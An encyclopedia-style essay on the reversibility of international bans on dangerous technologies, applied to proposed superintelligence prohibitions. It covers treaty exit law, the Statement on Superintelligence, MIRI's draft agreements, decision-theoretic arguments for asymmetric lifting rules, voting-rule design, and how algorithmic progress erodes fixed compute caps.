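# Reversibility of international bans on dangerous technologies

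## How an international ban comes to an end

An international ban on a dangerous technology is a binding rule, usually part of a treaty, under which states agree not to develop, keep or use the technology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and it has no end date. Other bans are moratoria, which are meant to be temporary. A government may later want to be released from either kind of ban, perhaps because the danger has passed or because a rival has begun to cheat. A ban's reversibility is how easily its members can undo it, and how many of them have to agree.

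Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that proposals for AI bans have focused on the restrictions and paid little attention to how the bans would end, although governments would want to know that before signing.

### Four ways out

The members of a treaty can lift a ban by agreeing to end or loosen it for everyone. Clear cases are rare, and the closest one in Finke's survey of arms-control and environmental treaties is a replacement. In 2010, Russia and the United States agreed on New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, to replace their earlier agreement on the same subject.

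A treaty with a fixed term can end without anyone deciding to end it. New START had a ten-year term and could be extended by at most five years. The United States and Russia used the full extension, and the treaty has now expired.

Withdrawal is one state's lawful exit from a treaty that still binds the others. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. In this case the withdrawal ended the treaty, because it had only two sides.

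The last way a ban can end is by erosion, in which the treaty stays in force while members violate it or reinterpret it until little of the ban is left. No state has formally left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation of it.

These endings overlap in practice. Russia suspended its participation in New START before the expiry date, alleging American non-compliance, so the treaty was already eroding when it lapsed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size and guns of warships, also eroded before it ended. Several parties broke it, some only in spirit, before Japan gave notice. Under the treaty's terms, a single notice ended the agreement for all the powers, so Japan's exit lifted the limits for everyone, although no other party had voted to lift them.

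Finke distinguishes between exit because an agreement has achieved its purpose and exit by a member that wants to leave even though it has not. A good design makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely. Yet none of the treaties in the survey sets criteria that would end the whole agreement once met, and their exit clauses deal mainly with states that want to leave early. Anyone who proposes ending a ban once the technology is proven safe therefore has little precedent to draw on.

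### The default law of treaties

If a treaty has no rules on how it ends, general international law applies. Most of that law is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969 and which came into force in 1980 (FCDO, 1980).

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can end, or a party can withdraw, either as the treaty itself provides or at any time if all parties agree after consulting any other states that have consented to be bound. The default rule for lifting a ban is therefore unanimity. If a hundred states conclude a ban and the treaty doesn't say how it can end, any one of them can keep it in place. If the treaty instead allows a three-quarters vote to end the ban, blocking takes twenty-six states. Supporters of a supermajority clause (one that requires a set share of votes above half) usually present it as a safeguard.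 Such a clause makes a ban harder to lift than a simple majority rule would, but easier to lift than having no clause.

Under Article 56, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on termination or withdrawal, unless the parties are shown to have intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice. How this would apply to a ban on a weapon or an AI system is open to argument. Arms-control treaties commonly contain a withdrawal clause, which could be cited as evidence that such treaties by nature permit withdrawal. The counterargument is that drafters who knew these clauses were common must have left one out on purpose.

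Article 62 allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke suggests that the most likely trigger for an AI agreement would be a state outside it gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That is plausible as a motive but doubtful as a legal ground, because any competent drafter would foresee it, and a treaty that contains measures against outsiders proves that the parties did. A state that wants to leave because the technology has become safe faces the same difficulty. If the treaty lists safety as a reason for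 lifting the ban, its members plainly foresaw that the technology might become safe.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when one member commits a material breach of a multilateral treaty, the others can suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement. Any one of them can also suspend the treaty for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". A ban on a technology that one violator could use against everybody would seem to meet this condition, so if one member is proven to have cheated, the others might lawfully be released from the ban, at least for a time.

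Under Article 65, a state that invokes any of these grounds must notify the other parties of its claim and its reasons, and must normally wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. These rules cannot physically stop a great power from leaving. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the content as customary law. Finke, who considers a hypothetical AI agreement among the NATO states and China, assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The default law determines whether a state that leaves is in the right, and therefore how much its reputation suffers.

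### The Statement on Superintelligence

These rules became relevant to AI on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* (text shared by the forum user plex, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is" both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

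The institute set out to show broad support for a prohibition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), the launch announcement now on the institute's website, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell as signatories, along with Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. A retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former president of Ireland, the Pope's adviser on AI, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and five Nobel laureates also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Statement had 32,214 signatures soon after the launch and more than 50,000 by the time of that newsletter. The Future of Life Institute's Statement page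 has since shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) places the 2025 Statement between two earlier texts. The first, an open letter published by the same institute in March 2023, asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The second, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and asked for no particular policy. Mowshowitz considers the 2025 Statement more prescriptive than the sentence about extinction and much narrower than the pause letter, since it leaves ordinary AI development alone.

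The most important difference from the pause letter, for how a ban would end, is that the Statement sets no length. The letter's pause was to last at least six months. More time could have been requested later, but anyone could tell when the six months had passed. The Statement's ban would last until the world had changed in two respects, which might take three years or fifty, or might never happen.

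The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient for ending the ban, so governments could keep it even after finding that both were met. The text also does not provide for the ban to lapse automatically once the conditions hold, so some body would have to decide to lift it. In the launch announcement, Russell denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair account of the intention, but a rule that forbids development until further notice is a ban in the ordinary legal meaning, and the safety measures enter only as a reason to end it.

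According to Mowshowitz, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the exit clause. Ball said he would have stayed silent about a flat "we shouldn't do this ever", but he worried about the idea of "until proven safe". He could not see how research would go on in practice under such a rule, and he thought any body able to enforce it worldwide would have dangerous power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had thought the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. Both reactions make sense. A ban with conditions leaves open the possibility that the technology will one day be welcome, but it also requires someone to run the tests and certify the result, which a permanent ban does not.

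Legislators have since proposed permanent bans. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and review processes in place, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Only the pause has a condition for ending. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the ban would be permanent and that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress. A British private member's bill from the same month, described in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), would also prohibit superintelligence domestically and work towards international agreement on prohibiting the most powerful systems. Even a "permanent" ban in an ordinary statute can be repealed by a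 later Congress or Parliament through its ordinary procedure, whereas ending a treaty with no exit clause requires, by default, the consent of every party. Moving a ban from national to international law can therefore change how reversible it is, even if the wording of the prohibition stays the same.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to turn the Statement into treaty language. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published the draft in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. It combines a compute cap (an upper limit on the calculations used to train an AI model) with restrictions on research that would advance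 AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification.

Scher and colleagues propose capping training runs at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Members would also have to place all but small clusters of AI chips in facilities open to inspection. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, potentially decades.

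Governments could lift a cap of this kind gradually by raising the number in steps. Finke therefore distinguishes a relaxation condition, which must be met before the limits loosen, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. A high enough cap is equivalent to no agreement, so a series of modest relaxations can have the same result as a single vote to terminate.

A fixed cap on computation can also become less effective without anyone cheating. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a developer using 10^24 FLOP four years into the agreement could match what had taken 3^4, or 81, times as much at the start, about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is a large part of the case for restricting research as well as computation, and it means that members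 may have to keep lowering the cap to keep the ban as strict as it was at the start.

### Evidence, judges and votes

Disputes about lifting a ban tend to conflate three separate questions: how much evidence is needed, who decides whether it exists, and by what vote. The Statement describes the required evidence in general terms. It has no voting rule and only partly indicates who decides, since "scientific consensus" could mean either a finding that scientists make themselves or a state of opinion that governments interpret.

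The MIRI draft, by contrast, is more specific about who must agree than about what evidence they need. MIRI's *Summary* explains that fundamental changes require consensus in an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block them. Scher and colleagues suggest only possible kinds of evidence, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), and leave the details open. The Vienna Convention's default rule requires the consent of all the parties but no evidence.

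A strict rule about who must agree to lift a ban does not make up for a loose standard of evidence. Two governments with a veto each could lift a ban on weak evidence if both came to want the technology badly enough. A ban could also stand after a panel of scientists was satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that lifting it was safe, because one government with a veto profits from the ban or distrusts the panel. Finke points out that states might weigh the risks differently from any expert council they appointed, some more cautiously and others less, and that they would feel its verdict as a loss of sovereignty.

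Evidence that a ban is no longer working could end it, even if the technology is as dangerous as ever. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders could one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project elsewhere against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that decided the ban had failed might not wait for a vote, because the draft agreement lets a member withdraw on twelve months' notice.

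## The case for making a ban harder to lift than to keep

An asymmetric rule makes loosening a ban harder than imposing, keeping or tightening it. The Statement on Superintelligence contains such a rule, since it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but none for starting it. Supporters of such rules usually argue that a mistaken decision to lift a ban may be permanent, while a mistaken refusal lasts only until the next decision. Waiting also gives members time to learn whether lifting the ban would be a mistake. Supporters add that annual reviews give a ban's opponents many chances to lift it, that they need to succeed only once, and that those who would profit have strong reasons to keep trying.

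### Two kinds of error

Suppose the member countries review a ban once a year. They can lift it while the technology is still dangerous, or keep it after the technology has become safe. Let L be the loss from wrongly lifting the ban, and let D be the benefit lost by keeping it for one needless year.

If the members put the probability of disaster at p, lifting has an expected cost of p × L. Waiting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, because the year is wasted only if the technology was safe all along. Lifting is the better choice when p × L is smaller than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

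p < D / (D + L)

If L is 100 times D, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The members should then lift the ban only if they are about 99% sure that no disaster will follow.

| Loss from a wrong lifting (L), in years of delay (D) | Lift only if the probability of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to L, so doubling D has the same effect as halving L. Either change moves the threshold from about 1% to about 2%. Someone who thinks each year of a ban causes many deaths will therefore accept more risk than someone who thinks it lowers economic growth by a few points.

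For now, the exact ratio may not matter much. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. At that level of risk, lifting the ban makes sense only if the disaster would be less than nine times as bad as one more year of delay, and hardly anyone would say extinction is. The ratio starts to matter once research has brought the estimate down to 1% or 0.1%. Two governments could then agree on all the evidence and still disagree about lifting the ban, because they value the lost years differently.

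L can be very large, but the rule is useful only if it is finite. Some people argue that extinction would also deprive all future generations of their lives, and that no finite benefit could outweigh this loss. The threshold for lifting the ban would then be a zero probability of disaster, which no research could establish. Anyone who accepts this argument wants a permanent ban, even if the treaty contains conditions for lifting it.

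The same comparison of errors can guide how strict a ban's limits should be. Scher and colleagues chose a low compute cap because nobody knows how much training makes an AI model dangerous, and they consider a cap that is too high far more harmful than one that is too low.

### The value of waiting

The decision rule compares lifting the ban now with waiting a year and then choosing correctly, so it assumes that the members will know more by then. In the 1970s, economists studying land and wildlife worked out how much this matters. The classic papers are Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and an article Claude Henry published the same year.

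*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model in its simplest form. An owner can develop a piece of land now, which can't be undone, or preserve it and decide again later. The future benefits are uncertain now. The owner will learn them before the second decision, but can act on that knowledge only if the land is still undeveloped.

Option value is the difference between the expected result of choosing after learning and the best expected result of choosing on today's averages:

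option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E is the expected value. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on risk aversion. Cost-benefit analysts long ignored it by replacing uncertain benefits with averages, and Fisher admits doing the same.

Lifting a ban corresponds to developing the land. Suppose a safe technology would bring benefits of 1 over the next year and 20 after that, while an unsafe one would cause a disaster with a harm of 100. The probability of disaster is 5%. If members will learn nothing more about the risk, lifting the ban next year has an expected value of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14. If they will know by then whether the technology is safe, they can lift the ban only if it is, which raises the expected value to 0.95 × 20 = 19. The information is worth 5, and waiting for it gives up less than 1 in expected benefits,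 so they should wait even though lifting the ban now has a positive expected value.

Fisher explains that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn, so if no information will arrive, the option value is zero. A year later the members would face the same choice with the same 5% risk, and they would have lost a year of benefits. Without learning, the choice is between lifting the ban now and never lifting it. If never lifting it means losing fifty years of benefits, refusal forgoes 50D, and with L at 100D the threshold rises from 1% to a third. A critic of a strict ban can therefore agree with its supporters about the danger and still reject their conclusion because little would be learned from research under the ban. Dean Ball raises this kind of objection when he questions how research could continue under the Statement's prohibition.

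The case for making a ban harder to lift than to keep therefore depends partly on how people learn about a technology's risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when a society learns about a new technology's risks over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may discover some harms only by using the technology, in which case delaying adoption would not reveal them.

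In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, and wider adoption makes any harm more likely to show. Suppose the benefit is 1 per period, the possible damage is 100, and the planner values the second period at 95% of the first. If the planner learns nothing from use, it should adopt AI when the probability of harm is below 1%. If use reveals harm and the planner can reverse adoption, full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of about 2%. If adoption is irreversible, the limit for full adoption falls to about 0.5%, although a smaller trial may be worthwhile above that.

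So even a model that favours learning through use supports more caution when a choice cannot be reversed. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and a society can recover and learn from these. A first disaster with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Researchers can still learn a good deal from the ordinary use of weaker AI systems, which is a reason for a ban to leave those systems legal.

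*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both through use and through the passage of time. It shows that the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far a technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Advancing slowly preserves the option of stopping later. The result supports caution about irreversible steps, but the regulator in the model can raise the cap as soon as the evidence justifies it, without meeting any special requirement.

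### Repeated attempts

Suppose a technology remains dangerous for 20 years, and at each annual review the members have a 5% chance of wrongly lifting the ban. The chance that the ban survives all 20 reviews is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that the members wrongly lift it is 64%. If the chance of error at each review is 1%, the 20-year risk is 18%. To keep that risk below 5%, the members would have to hold the error rate to about 0.25% per review.

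Holding fewer reviews also reduces the risk of lifting a ban by mistake. With a 5% error rate and a review every five years, the members would vote four times in 20 years, and the chance of mistakenly lifting the ban would be 19%. That is only slightly higher than the chance with annual reviews and a 1% error rate. The drawback is that a safe technology might have to wait up to five years for the next vote.

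These figures overstate the danger because they treat the reviews as independent. The same governments consult many of the same experts from year to year, so if they rightly refuse to lift a ban one year, they will probably refuse again the next. If every review were bound to reach the same decision, 20 reviews would be no riskier than one. In practice, elections, crises and newly published results would give the members new chances to make a mistake, so the true risk lies between 5% and 64%.

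*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem in which the risk grows with the number of decision-makers rather than the number of years. Each of N well-meaning agents can take a step that affects everyone, and each estimates its value with some random error. If the step is harmful and each agent has a probability p of judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the paper's example of a clearly harmful step, this chance reaches about 50% with four agents. In another example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic one does it anyway.

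Under the unilateralist's curse, a dangerous technology gets developed if even one of many actors is optimistic enough to go ahead. A ban counters this by replacing their separate decisions with a joint one. Repeated votes on whether to lift the ban bring part of the problem back, because the outcome then depends on how members judge the technology in their most optimistic year.

However, Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any one agent can block a good step, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can with their vetoes. If twenty states could each veto the lifting of a ban, and each had an independent 5% chance of misjudging a safe technology as dangerous, the chance of a wrongful veto would again be 64%. Instead of a supermajority, one of their proposals is a simple majority vote among those able to act, which follows the middle estimate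 and ignores the extremes. In their calculations, this does nearly as well as deciding with perfect knowledge.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that restraint may look bad in light of history, because many advances began with dissenters whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to defend acting alone. This objection to restraint is strong for technologies whose failures people can contain, but much weaker for a technology that might cause human extinction, because the historical record cannot include a failure that nobody survived.

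### Commercial pressure

The mistakes considered so far are made by people who want the best for everyone. Commercial interests add a bias towards lifting a ban. The profits from lifting a ban on superintelligence would go mostly to a few developers, their suppliers and the countries that host them, while the danger would fall on everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a new technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it does to society.

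Under the decision rule, if L is 100 times D, society should lift the ban only if the risk is below about 1%. A company that counts the whole benefit but only a tenth of the loss would favour lifting it at any risk below about 9%. At a 5% risk, the company could therefore sincerely favour lifting the ban without being wrong about any fact.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the stock market value of the chip maker Nvidia alone at $4 trillion. Companies of this size can afford to lobby at every review, whereas an ordinary citizen has little to gain from opposing any one attempt to lift a ban. Once the members have lifted it, people will buy, make and invest in the new products, so restoring the ban will be harder than keeping it would have been.

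A change of government can also undo an agreement. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, under a new president. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, asks how a halt to AI development could withstand short-term changes in domestic politics better than that deal did.

Commercial pressure does not always favour lifting a ban. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk notes that a superintelligence nobody can control would destroy its owners too, so a company that believed the warnings would have no reason to lobby to build one. Firms that sell today's AI might favour even an unnecessary ban because it would protect them from stronger competitors, and a government that was ahead when the ban began might favour it to stay ahead. A supermajority rule makes it harder for a lobby to get a ban lifted, but it also means that an opposing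 lobby can keep the ban by winning over fewer governments.

### The burden of proof

A burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. In environmental law, the best-known guidance on this is the precautionary principle. Under its moderate form, which states adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This form lets governments act before they have proof of harm, but it doesn't specify who must prove what once a ban is in place. A stronger form requires anyone proposing a potentially dangerous activity to prove first that it is safe.

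Campaigners for limits on AI have generally used the stronger form. The 2023 pause letter, which Gans quotes, called for safety protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Barnett and Scher would end a halt only when humanity has "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe, and they accept that this could take centuries.

The decision rule gives such phrases a rough numerical meaning. If both errors were equally bad, the members could lift a ban once the technology was more likely than not to be safe, which is the usual standard in a civil court. If wrongly lifting the ban would do 100 times as much harm as delay, they would need about 99% confidence, which is closer to the standard for a criminal conviction. This difference in harm justifies the heavier burden of proof without a separate principle of caution.

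Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Statement, compares superintelligence to the first nuclear test in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the London defence think tank RUSI. Before the 1945 test, some of the scientists involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that nobody has done the equivalent for superintelligence, since leading AI scientists warn that they know of no way to control it. However, the people who checked the 1945 calculations worked for the project that wanted to carry out the test, and a burden of proof offers little protection if the party that has to meet it also decides whether it has done so.

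The strong form of the principle also gives no guidance when both choices could cause irreversible harm. If a ban prevented the development of a technology that would have stopped a pandemic, its supporters could not prove that keeping the ban was safe either. The decision rule works better in such cases because it compares the two losses without requiring certainty about either.

### From strict evidence to a supermajority

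The arguments so far justify demanding strong evidence before lifting a ban, but they do not establish how many votes lifting it should take. A treaty could allow members to lift the ban only if a simple majority judged the probability of disaster to be below 1%. Requiring a three-quarters majority would add a second safeguard. Its effect would depend on how widely members' estimates differed, so it needs a separate justification.

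*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that votes on an irreversible project and can postpone the decision once. The voters know how the project would affect them now, but learn how it would affect them later only if they wait. A simple majority is the best rule in the basic case if the group cannot postpone, but a supermajority of between 64% and 67% is best if it can. One reason is that the best projects pass straight away, so those that come up for a second vote are worse than average and should need more votes to pass.

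In the same model, a supermajority rule can also make some voters less cautious. A voter who likes a project may support it at once for fear that it will not win enough votes later. If lifting a ban took three quarters of the votes, a government that saw a rare chance of reaching that number might vote yes before the evidence was complete. Messner and Polborn even find that being able to wait can leave a group worse off, because its members will not always use the extra time well.

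Moldovanu and Rosar (2019), in *Brexit*, make a stronger case for a high bar. They model an electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to take an irreversible step, such as leaving the European Union. Voters who expect everyone else to vote for short-term interests also expect the step to come soon whatever they do, so they have little reason to resist and vote for their own short-term interests too. The electorate can end up taking the step very quickly even if it would be better never to take it. Requiring a large enough supermajority prevents this, and they find that setting the bar too low can do much more harm than setting it too high. A similar process could undermine an AI ban. A government that expects others to lift the ban within a few years has little to gain from defending it, and may prefer to prepare for the race that will follow.

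Moldovanu and Rosar also examine an alternative to a supermajority, which is to require a simple majority in two successive votes. This rule prevents hasty decisions without the need to choose the right percentage, although it can delay a step worth taking. Two simple majorities often work better than two supermajorities. Moldovanu and Rosar also acknowledge the main democratic objection to supermajorities, that they let a minority impose the status quo on a majority that wants change.

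Neither model yields a percentage for a ban on superintelligence. The voters in them disagree mainly because the same decision would benefit some and hurt others, whereas governments reviewing an AI ban would also disagree about whether the technology is safe. Suppose a stricter voting rule cuts the chance of a mistaken lifting from 5% to 1% at each annual review, but raises the chance of rejecting a safe technology from 50% to 80%. If the technology is safe, the average needless delay rises from one year to four, which adds 3D of harm. If it stays dangerous for 20 years, the chance of disaster falls from 64% to 18%, which reduces the expected harm by 46D if L is 100D. The stricter rule is therefore worthwhile only if the technology has more than about a 6% chance of being dangerous. A voting rule that suits the early years of a ban may be too strict after decades of reassuring research.

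### Whether the choice to lift remains open

The case for waiting depends on members being able to lift the ban later. The OECD notes in its discussion of option value that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. During a long ban, laboratories might close, researchers might move to other fields, and members might lose the ability to agree on lifting it.

Wrongly keeping a ban for another year is a small mistake only if the members can correct it the next year, and the more votes they need, the less likely that is. Suppose that under some rule a refusal lasts ten years on average. Each mistaken refusal then does 10D of harm, and with L at 100D the threshold rises from 1% to 9%. The members should then accept more risk when they vote, because they may not get another chance for a long time. If nobody can satisfy the rule, keeping the ban is as irreversible as lifting it, and the original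 argument for asymmetry no longer applies.

### Whether waiting is safe

The simple decision rule also leaves out any danger from waiting itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of building a stronger AI model from the danger of running existing ones. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues throughout. A ban avoids most of the second danger if it starts while AI is still weak, but not if it starts after developers have deployed barely controllable systems.

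In Gan's model, much also depends on what researchers do with the time. A pause produces no safety research if all the computers go on serving customers. In a scenario based on estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed leads to a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. If developers first put all their computing power into safety research and then resume their ordinary path, the chance can fall to 8%. But this requires safety research to be productive, and nobody has measured how productive it is. If it is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk below a ceiling of about 1% without delaying development by more than a year.

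Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed compute cap and can also make a ban harder to enforce. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that if consumer hardware ever became sufficient to train powerful AI, the measures needed to prevent superintelligence would be more burdensome and fail sooner. Barnett and Scher share the concern but add that new ideas may become harder to find, especially for rogue developers without access to large computers.

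Dangers unrelated to AI can also grow during a ban. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that a safe superintelligence could reduce most other threats to human survival, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it prolongs those threats. By this reasoning, delay reduces the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined.

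The decision rule can take these dangers into account. Let w be the probability that, during a year of waiting, an equally bad disaster occurs that lifting the ban would have prevented. The threshold then becomes approximately (D + wL) / (D + L). With L at 100D and w at 1%, the threshold doubles from 1% to 2%. With w at 10%, it is about 11%, and a government that puts the danger of superintelligence at 10% should lift the ban. But w covers only dangers that lifting the ban would reduce. The spread of cheap, powerful hardware would make a ban easier to evade, but lifting the ban would not stop that spread, so it is mainly a reason for stricter enforcement.

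## Voting rules for lifting a ban

Drafters who want a ban to be hard to lift must decide how many votes lifting it should take, and whose votes count. MIRI has produced two draft treaties with different voting rules. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the book's website and gives most decisions to a council of fifteen states. The later one, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, leaves them to the United States and China. Both drafts start from a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP and share much of their wording, so the effect of the voting rules is easy to see.

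### The two MIRI drafts

The council in the book's treaty consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the parties for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. The council first tries to reach consensus on any change to a technical limit such as the compute cap. If it has not done so within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so raising the cap takes eight votes when all fifteen members vote and six when only ten do. The elected members could therefore raise it even if all five permanent members objected.

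The text of the treaty is much harder to change. Under Article XIV of the If Anyone Builds It treaty, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The treaty has no end date, so ending the ban altogether would require an amendment. If 150 states have joined and each has an independent 1% chance of objecting to a well-founded proposal to lift the ban, the chance that none objects is 0.99^150, or about 22%.

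The commentary in the If Anyone Builds It draft presents this difficulty as protection against "short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". It protects the provisions, but a council majority can still relax the thresholds. The council could keep the prohibition on superintelligence and raise the cap to 10^30 FLOP, which would make the prohibition nearly meaningless. An outvoted state could argue that so large an increase was a "fundamental revision" and needed an amendment. But the council also rules on disputes under the treaty, so it would be judging its own decision.

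Granting an exemption takes more votes than raising the cap. Under Article IV of the If Anyone Builds It treaty, the council can allow training above the cap for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but only by a two-thirds vote. With all fifteen members present, it takes ten votes to exempt one kind of medical project and eight to raise the cap for everybody. A majority that failed to get an exemption could therefore raise the cap instead. If the aim is to make loosening difficult, raising the cap should require the larger majority.

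The November agreement has no such gap. Its Executive Council of the United States and China decides by consensus. An expert agency called the Coalition Technical Body can change the cap and other technical limits, but either government can veto its decisions. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees on them. The other parties have no vote, but they can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, and the council may invite some of them to its debates. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond quickly and that it reflects which countries lead in AI. The United States and China could also lift the ban for every other member without asking them, whereas under the book's treaty any one of those members could block this.

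Both drafts let the director-general of the expert agency immediately change the compute cap, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Neither draft says that the director-general may only tighten the limits. A security risk will usually be a reason to tighten them, but a director-general could also loosen them by claiming that members urgently needed larger models to defend themselves against an outsider.

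| Decision | The book's treaty | The November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Change the compute cap | Majority of a 15-member council | Technical body, with a veto for the US and China |
| Exempt an activity from the cap | Two thirds of the council | Technical body, with a veto for the US and China |
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of the council | Both the US and China |
| Amend the text or end the ban | Every party | Both the US and China |

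The entries for the November agreement describe its initial council. Other powerful states could join later, and each new member would also have a veto.

### Unanimity and the eroding cap

Requiring unanimity makes whatever rule is in force harder to change. Under the November agreement, either government can block a lower cap as well as a higher one. Blocking a lower cap can do harm because a fixed cap becomes less strict as training becomes more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer who kept to the cap could after five years train a model that would have required 3^5, or 243, times the cap at the start, about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 80 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

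To keep the ban as strict as it was on the first day, the members would have to cut the cap to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins. The required cap would fall below that monitoring threshold after a little over four years. From then on, a training run that nobody had to report could produce a model as capable as any that the cap had originally allowed. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, can complete a run of that size in about a week, and the agreement lets owners keep clusters of up to sixteen such chips outside monitored facilities. The members would therefore have to agree to lower the monitoring threshold and the cluster limit as well as the cap. If one of the two governments refused each time, the ban would loosen every year without a vote.

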